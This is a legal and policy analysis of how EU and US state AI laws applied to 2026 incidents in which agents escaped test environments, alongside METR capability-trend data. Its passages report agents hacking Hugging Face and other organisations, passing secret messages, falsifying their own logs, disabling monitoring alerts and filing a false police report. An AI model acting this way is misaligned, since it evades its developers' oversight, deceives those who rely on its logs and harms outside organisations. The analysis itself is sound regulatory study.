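The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, though it risks a fine if it replies with false information. For general-purpose models, ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine. Euractiv describes an intermediate step, in which the Commission sends a second request and can impose a fine only if the company ignores that one too. The largest companies replied, so the difference has not affected them so far.

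### From general questions to the incidents

The Commission would not name any of the recipients until Virkkunen did so on 9 October, in an interview with European news agencies. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

Five days later, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Euronews' report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into other organisations. According to Euronews, the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after finding them insufficient. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report.

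The AI Office was plainly looking into Anthropic and OpenAI in October, but "investigating" may be too strong a word, since it was apparently using requests for information rather than formal proceedings. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen confirmed an investigation of the two companies in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. Constantin, who quotes from the speech, notes that she named no companies in it. In November, Virkkunen was still describing an investigation as something the Commission could open later.

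It is also unclear whether the October reports concerned new letters or the ones from August. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes detailed questions about the incidents, but the topics it lists are security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same as in August. According to Virkkunen, the questions about specific incidents came later.

She gave that account to four journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On Friday 6 November it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the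 press, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Later that month the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* listed the questions more fully. The Commission had asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, had contributed questions. On 23 November the AI Office briefed the panel on the enforcement work so far. The account mentions no finding of infringement and no fine.

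The Commission sent its first questions devoted to the incidents more than sixteen weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. In its defence, the Commission had no power to demand anything for the first three weeks after the attack, and it was in contact with both companies throughout. Its decision to send general questions first is harder to explain, since the most urgent subject was already in the news.

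The Act does not make clear what a company has to report. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a server and copies a few files may have done none of these things. The code is stricter, because its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days.

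A case in September raised the question of how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", after a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's headline treats the missing report as a breach of the rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear on this point.

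### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

All these questions concern models that were being tested. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions".

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's position rely on this exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic were running internal evaluations in environments meant to be sealed. The lawyers argue that a model that escapes by accident is still under test and has not been launched as a product. The exception for real-world conditions does not help the Commission much, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to try out its agents on Hugging Face.

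A Commission official gave Euronews a different view. Punto Informatico reports the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's report is slightly more cautious, saying that the Act can apply in such a case.

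The official's position has some support in the rest of the law. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk, which may be months before launch, so some of the Act's duties begin before a model is on sale. Virkkunen has likewise argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exemption makes most sense as protection for research that affects nobody outside the laboratory, which is no longer the case once agents use stolen credentials on another company's servers.

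Even so, the exemption as written depends on whether the model is on the market and does not mention whether the test stays contained. A duty to notify the Commission about a planned model is also much smaller than a duty to run safe tests, and lawmakers could have wanted the first without the second. The two companies' signatures on the code do not settle the question either, because a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the law it helps companies follow.

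The Hugging Face attack may be easier to settle than the general dispute, because one of the two OpenAI models involved was already on the market, and the exemption doesn't obviously cover further tests on a model that customers are using. An attack by unreleased models alone would be harder to settle. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

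A fine for the July attack would face a separate obstacle. The duties already applied then, but the Commission had no power to punish breaches until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not apply this power to earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company never corrected, or a false answer to one of its requests.

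Even if the official is right, the Act would apply to an unreleased model only after its containment had failed. The AI Office could ask why it failed, but might not be able to require stronger containment beforehand. SB 1047 would have gone further, because its exemption for evaluations did not extend to cybersecurity, safety protocols or incident reports. If the lawyers are right, a developer could test a dangerous model for months, lose control of it and then decide never to sell it, without having to report the incident to the AI Office. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final ruling, but it can hear a case only after a company challenges a Commission decision.

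## SB 53 and the state laws that followed: what they cover

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models whether or not they are on the market. A developer must report a critical safety incident even if the model involved has run only on the company's own computers, so the European dispute over models under test hardly arises. But very few kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the law had been in force for six months, but California officials concluded that the attack was not reportable.

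### Duties and penalties

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do about safety, whereas SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The definition includes unfinished models, whereas Executive Order 14110 was ambiguous about them. A developer counts as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a company that first passes that threshold during 2026 has only the lighter duties until January 2027.

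| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | At or before release |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | At or before release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
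| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models against theft and responds to incidents. It must also address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

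Companies, not the state, set the standards they must meet. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a virology test, the company breaks the law by releasing one that scores 65%. A competitor whose framework promises only to consider the score could lawfully release a model with the same score. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

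A smaller developer's transparency report needs little more than basic product information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also describe its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies were already publishing with new models.

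A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that it keeps to itself or shares mainly for evaluation. The state routinely learns about such models only from the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. On the default schedule, a large developer would have sent about two of these before the July attack. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent any or whether they mentioned weaknesses in its test environment.

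SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for this or forbid it by contract. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

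A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't, because the penalty section applies only to large developers.

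### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 introduced the definition of catastrophic risk that New York and Illinois later used. It covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

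The reporting duty depends on a separate definition. A *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

- *Weight theft or tampering*: someone accesses, modifies or copies out the weights (the parameters) of a frontier model without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- *Catastrophe*: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- *Loss of control*: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
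- *Deception*: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm". They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the narrower bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent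 technology companies, still opposed it.

### Whether the July attack was reportable

On 10 August 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about most of the definition.

Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, so weight theft was possible when OpenAI's agents broke in. But Hugging Face found that they had reached some customer datasets and no customer-facing models. Even if they had copied a frontier model, SB 53 would have required a report only if the theft had caused death or injury. The law's whistleblower chapter defines this category more broadly, to include property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees are covered and does not expand what a company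 must report.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt. The injury condition can produce odd results. A developer whose escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers would have to report a loss of control if a patient died as a result, but not if the staff switched to paper records in time to keep every patient safe.

The catastrophe category is a little more open to argument, but it probably doesn't cover small harms. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it materialises only when something of that size happens. Evading a developer's control is one of the behaviours listed under catastrophic risk, so one could argue that the risk materialised when the agents got out and that any resulting harm counts, however small. But then most escapes that did some damage would be reportable as catastrophes,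 and the injury condition for loss of control would have almost no purpose.

OpenAI might have had to file a report under the deception category. The agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log deceives whoever reads it, and OpenAI relied on its logs to monitor the agents. It is less clear whether the agents intended to subvert the monitoring, but the most natural explanation for the false entries is that they were hiding their activity.

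SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to those "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, summarising the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. A company that tests whether a model will lie to its supervisors should not have to report every lie, but the attack happened while OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack.

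The last condition is the hardest to settle. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI could argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that the attack only revealed an existing risk. However, SB 1047 required the event itself to increase the risk, while SB 53 only requires the model's behaviour to demonstrate an increase, which an event that reveals a previously unrecognised danger arguably does. OpenAI's own description supports this reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

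So there is a reasonable but not conclusive case that OpenAI had to report the attack. Snow may not have had the facts he needed to assess that case, because he testified 16 days before METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour. His office did not change its position afterwards. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the law could still require OpenAI to report this one.

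A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The duty to report would still depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much risk this demonstrated.

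A report on the July attack would have added little to public knowledge. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its 15 days to report would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after it announced the attack. The state's form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The main benefit would have been to put the attack before the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

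The deadline also runs from the day a developer *discovers* an incident. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. If OpenAI missed them, its deadline for reporting the escape would not yet have started. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report later than a careful one without breaking the 15-day rule.

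### California's response

OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called in August for California to strengthen SB 53. It had little to lose by asking, because it had already announced the attack and a broader reporting duty would also apply to its competitors.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered recommendations on outside evaluators and a kill switch. They arrived on 18 November, and he then wanted legislators to act within 30 days. The regular session's deadline for passing bills was 31 August, so a vote before he leaves office in early January would in practice need a special session, which a governor can call by proclamation. A law from a special session takes effect on the ninety-first day after the session ends, unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure by a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in December 2026 might therefore not apply until March 2027. At the start of December,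 SB 53 still applied as Newsom had signed it.

Newsom's office had defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. It provides for an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the three definitions that determine who is covered: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which in the state's view excluded the July attack. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass them.

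### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the attack by early September, without waiting for a new law, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

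The California Attorney General sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to act to end a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law can show that a practice was "unlawful" by proving a breach of some other statute. Several of the state's allegations resemble breaches of SB 53:

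- The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework.
- The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.
- The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). SB 53 protects covered employees who do.

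None of these would automatically breach SB 53. An internal policy may not be part of the published framework, a misleading statement about test security may not concern catastrophic risk, and the law excuses statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But OpenAI could have broken the law in July even if it had no duty to report the attack.

Outside its whistleblower chapter, SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, while the older Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let Bonta ask a judge to make OpenAI change its testing and give up profits. But the maximum penalty for a single violation is much higher under SB 53, at $1 million compared with $2,500 under the older laws. Even if a judge counted all 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

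The nuisance claim depends heavily on potential harm. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK explains. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that its agents broke into only a few organisations. If the court accepts that a risk to everyone on the internet is enough, the older nuisance law would cover events that SB 53 leaves out because nobody was injured.

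Four days before Bonta's lawsuit, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. The non-profits could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can.

Their complaint lists events that a broader reporting law might have covered. AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and got around a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data. None of these allegations involves a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 would have required a developer to report them only if its model had also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

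### The law as a source of evidence

The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators meant it as a first step. In its findings, the legislature describes a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and argues that timely incident reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. On this view, legislators did not know enough in 2025 to write detailed safety rules, so they wrote a law that would help them learn. They kept its duties light deliberately, the defence goes, and it would be unfair to criticise the law for failing to prevent an attack.

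The public evidence produced under SB 53 consists of frameworks and transparency reports. Large developers have published detailed system cards in 2026, including the one in which OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had published a similar card for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, and according to the law's own findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. So little of this publication can be credited to SB 53. Its contribution is to make the documents compulsory and penalize false statements in them, which should matter most for companies that would otherwise publish less.

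Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. That would be unsurprising for a law about future dangers, but it also means that companies and officials had no examples of a reportable incident when the reporting system started.

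California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services is due to produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027, a year after the duty to report incidents began. They will leave out anything that could reveal trade secrets or threaten security. The attorney general must publish similar summaries of whistleblower reports from the same date. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting system has received useful confidential warnings or nothing at all.

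Most of what the public knows about loss of control in 2026 came from elsewhere. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack and chose to let outside investigators in. Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control. The state complains that even its subpoenas produced mostly blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

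SB 53 has therefore been a poor source of evidence about incidents, at least in public, mainly because it defines them too narrowly. Catastrophes are rare, so legislators who want to learn before one happens need reports of near misses, but SB 53 limits most reports to cases in which someone has already been hurt. Supporters can reply that the law is less than a year old and that legislators can now correct the specific defect that the July attack exposed. The defect is easy to fix, for example by removing the injury condition from the definition of loss of control. A broader definition would also bring in trivial cases, and OpenAI's 80 incidents may include many of these, but the Office of Emergency Services could sort through 80 short reports.

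### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 keep the general design of California's SB 53. They differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents to the state and in who checks companies' claims.

From 1 January 2027, New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California will probably receive reports sooner as a result, because the same companies come under both laws and gain little by waiting once they have reported to New York. But a shorter deadline doesn't make companies report events that fall outside the definition of an incident.

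SB 53 has a provision to limit duplicate reporting, but it covers only overlap with federal requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Congress had not passed one by the start of December 2026.

Illinois will go further than SB 53 by requiring independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. Under SB 53, the state mostly has to rely on a company's account of its own safety work until the attorney general investigates. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it describes and followed the limits it set.

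Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so its audit requirement was not a reaction to the attack. But California's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own testing policies, and an auditor could have looked for such a breach in advance.

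## How far apart the laws and the capabilities were

The EU AI Act entered into force 350 days before OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. The Act's duties for frontier models began 16 days after that rating, and the Commission could enforce them only 381 days after it. The Act was therefore about a year early, almost exactly on time, or about a year late, depending on which of these dates is used.

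### The gaps in days

The table marks a lead with a plus sign and a lag with a minus sign. The gaps for the espionage campaign run from 15 September 2025, because Anthropic said only that it detected the campaign in mid-September. The gaps for the Hugging Face attack run from its first day.

| Legal date | High rating in biology, 17 July 2025 | Espionage campaign, mid-September 2025 | High rating in cybersecurity, 5 February 2026 | Hugging Face attack, 11 July 2026 |
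|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 signed, 30 October 2023 | +626 | +686 | +829 | +985 |
| First compulsory survey under the order, 26 January 2024 | +538 | +598 | +741 | +897 |
| EU AI Act signed, 13 June 2024 | +399 | +459 | +602 | +758 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, 1 August 2024 | +350 | +410 | +553 | +709 |
| EU duties apply, 2 August 2025 | −16 | +44 | +187 | +343 |
| SB 53 signed, 29 September 2025 | −74 | −14 | +129 | +285 |
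| RAISE Act signed, 19 December 2025 | −155 | −95 | +48 | +204 |
| SB 53 applies, 1 January 2026 | −168 | −108 | +35 | +191 |
| SB 315 signed, 6 July 2026 | −354 | −294 | −151 | +5 |
| EU duties enforceable, 2 August 2026 | −381 | −321 | −178 | −22 |
| RAISE Act applies, 1 January 2027 | −533 | −473 | −330 | −174 |
| Illinois audits begin, 1 January 2028 | −898 | −838 | −695 | −539 |

Five of the twelve rows contain both positive and negative gaps. SB 53 has both even for a single danger, cyberattack. Its duties began 35 days before OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity, so the law was slightly early by the declaration test. By the harm test it was late, because Anthropic had noticed state-backed hackers using Claude 108 days before the duties began.

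The 16-day European lag in biology is too small to support any conclusion. It would be 72 days if measured from Anthropic's precaution of 22 May 2025 instead of OpenAI's rating. But the trial with 153 novices ended on 22 August without finding a significant benefit from AI. If models could not yet help novices by then, the European duties took effect at least 20 days before the capability arrived.

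The Act's transition period can also make the lag much longer for individual models. Anthropic has until 2 August 2027 to make Claude Opus 4 comply, which is 802 days after it put the model under stronger protections.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before any of these events happened, so the large leads in the first two rows belong to an order that was no longer in force. He revoked it 122 days before Anthropic's precaution, 178 days before OpenAI's High rating in biology, about eight months before the espionage campaign and almost eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack.

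### What does not depend on the choice of dates

None of these rules required anything of a frontier developer for 194 days, from the revocation on 20 January 2025 until the European duties began on 2 August. No authority could penalise a breach of any of them until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, 346 days after the revocation. Both companies took their first biology precautions during those 194 days, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign within the 346 days. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and nobody had delayed it, its main duties would have started on 1 January 2025 and applied throughout both periods.

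The New York and Illinois duties begin after every event in the table, under any test of when a capability arrived. The executive order was signed before all of those events.

The order may not have ended too soon under every definition of a capability's arrival. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, beat the average human score on the virology troubleshooting questions. If that score is the threshold, the capability appeared a month before the EU AI Act became law. This threshold is weak, but it is the only one by which a dangerous capability appeared while the order was in force.

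The laws target the risk of catastrophe rather than the harm itself. Under a very strict test that counts only a catastrophe of the size defined in the state laws, every law still in force came early, because no such catastrophe is on the public record.

### Early, late and too narrow

A law can miss a capability because it lapses before the capability appears, because it takes effect too late, or because it is in force at the time but doesn't cover what happens. A law was too late, rather than too narrow, if an earlier start date would have brought the event within it.

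Executive Order 14110 was early, since it was gone before developers began to rate their models as dangerous.

The EU's enforcement powers took effect 22 days after the Hugging Face attack. If they had been in place in July, the Commission could have demanded documents at once, and it would not now face the argument that it cannot punish conduct from before August. There would still have been a dispute over whether the Act covers a model being tested, so the European rules may have been too narrow as well as too late.

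SB 53 had been in force for 191 days before the attack, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, so an earlier start would have made no difference. An earlier start probably would not have mattered for the espionage campaign either, although the law took effect 108 days too late to cover it. The campaign does not fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, because the hackers were customers misusing a model, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion.

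New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 114 days before the Hugging Face attack. The postponement moved that date to 174 days after the attack, delaying safety frameworks and other duties by 288 days. But the Act follows California's design closely, so even under the original date New York would probably have received no report in July either.

AI research automation has no matching law, because the American definitions do not name it and it is not among the four dangers that the European code requires providers to assess. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model was OpenAI's first external release to reach High in AI self-improvement, according to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The launch came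 107 days after the EU's enforcement powers began and 45 days before New York's duties start, though neither figure means much without a matching law.

### METR's time horizon

Days are a poor measure of how much a delay matters, because AI models may change much more in one year than in another. The most widely used measure of that change is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

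METR's contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, work through a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

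p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 11 hours and 59 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model can work alone, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

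The next table gives the best model's 50% horizon at each legal date. All values come from version 1.1 of the task suite, which METR (2026) released in January with 228 tasks, up from 170.

| Date | Legal event | Best model measured | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 signed | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| 26 January 2024 | First compulsory survey | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
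| 13 June 2024 | EU AI Act signed | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o | At least 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive order revoked | Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a month later | At most 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties apply | o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 signed | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
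| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act postponed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| 2 August 2026 | EU duties enforceable | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | None reliable |

Two entries are minimums because METR's January figures leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, which were newer than the models shown and probably somewhat better. The figures up to January 2026 predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

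### How far models moved before the duties began

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The EU left 24 months between entry into force and enforcement. At seven months per doubling, that allows about 3.4 doublings, or roughly an elevenfold increase. At four months per doubling, it allows six doublings, a 64-fold increase. At 89 days per doubling, the increase would be about 300-fold.

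An elevenfold increase from GPT-4o's five minutes gives just under an hour, and a 64-fold increase gives 5 hours and 20 minutes. The measured horizon had reached at least 16 hours by the time enforcement began. Five minutes is probably too low a starting point, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already out by August 2024. From 15 minutes, six doublings would give exactly 16 hours, but the seven-month rate would give less than three hours, a level Opus 4.6 had passed by February 2026 even at the bottom of its interval. The faster rates fit the EU's waiting period much better than the seven-month rate.

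The best measured horizon rose from 214 to 320 minutes in the three months between SB 53's signing and its taking effect, but the intervals overlap too much to show a clear change. The gaps in the other states are longer. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about ninefold between the RAISE Act's signing and its start in January 2027, and about 22-fold between the Illinois law's signing and its first compulsory audits.

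Such projections can go wrong within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The pace of progress may also have changed during the period that the laws cover. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). If so, Anthropic made about twice as much progress during the EU's second year of waiting as it would have at the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most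 of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to the assessment, much of the acceleration is due to models that Anthropic has not released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Companies usually declare a capability when they launch a product, so it may exist internally for months before it appears in the table above. If a law's lead over a capability is measured to the launch date, the lead could therefore be shorter than it looks, and any lag measured that way could be longer.

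### How much weight the horizons can bear

Exact values at the top of the range are not very trustworthy. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

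The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that doubles every model's horizon does not affect the doubling time, because the ratios between horizons stay the same. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger contractors on the harder tasks, which would change those ratios.

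Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems and finds that, for these systems, tasks between about two and thirty minutes hardly differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons in the early part of the EU's waiting period were mostly in this range, so the total number of doublings overstates how much harder the tasks became. The later doublings, after the duties began, reflect larger increases in difficulty.

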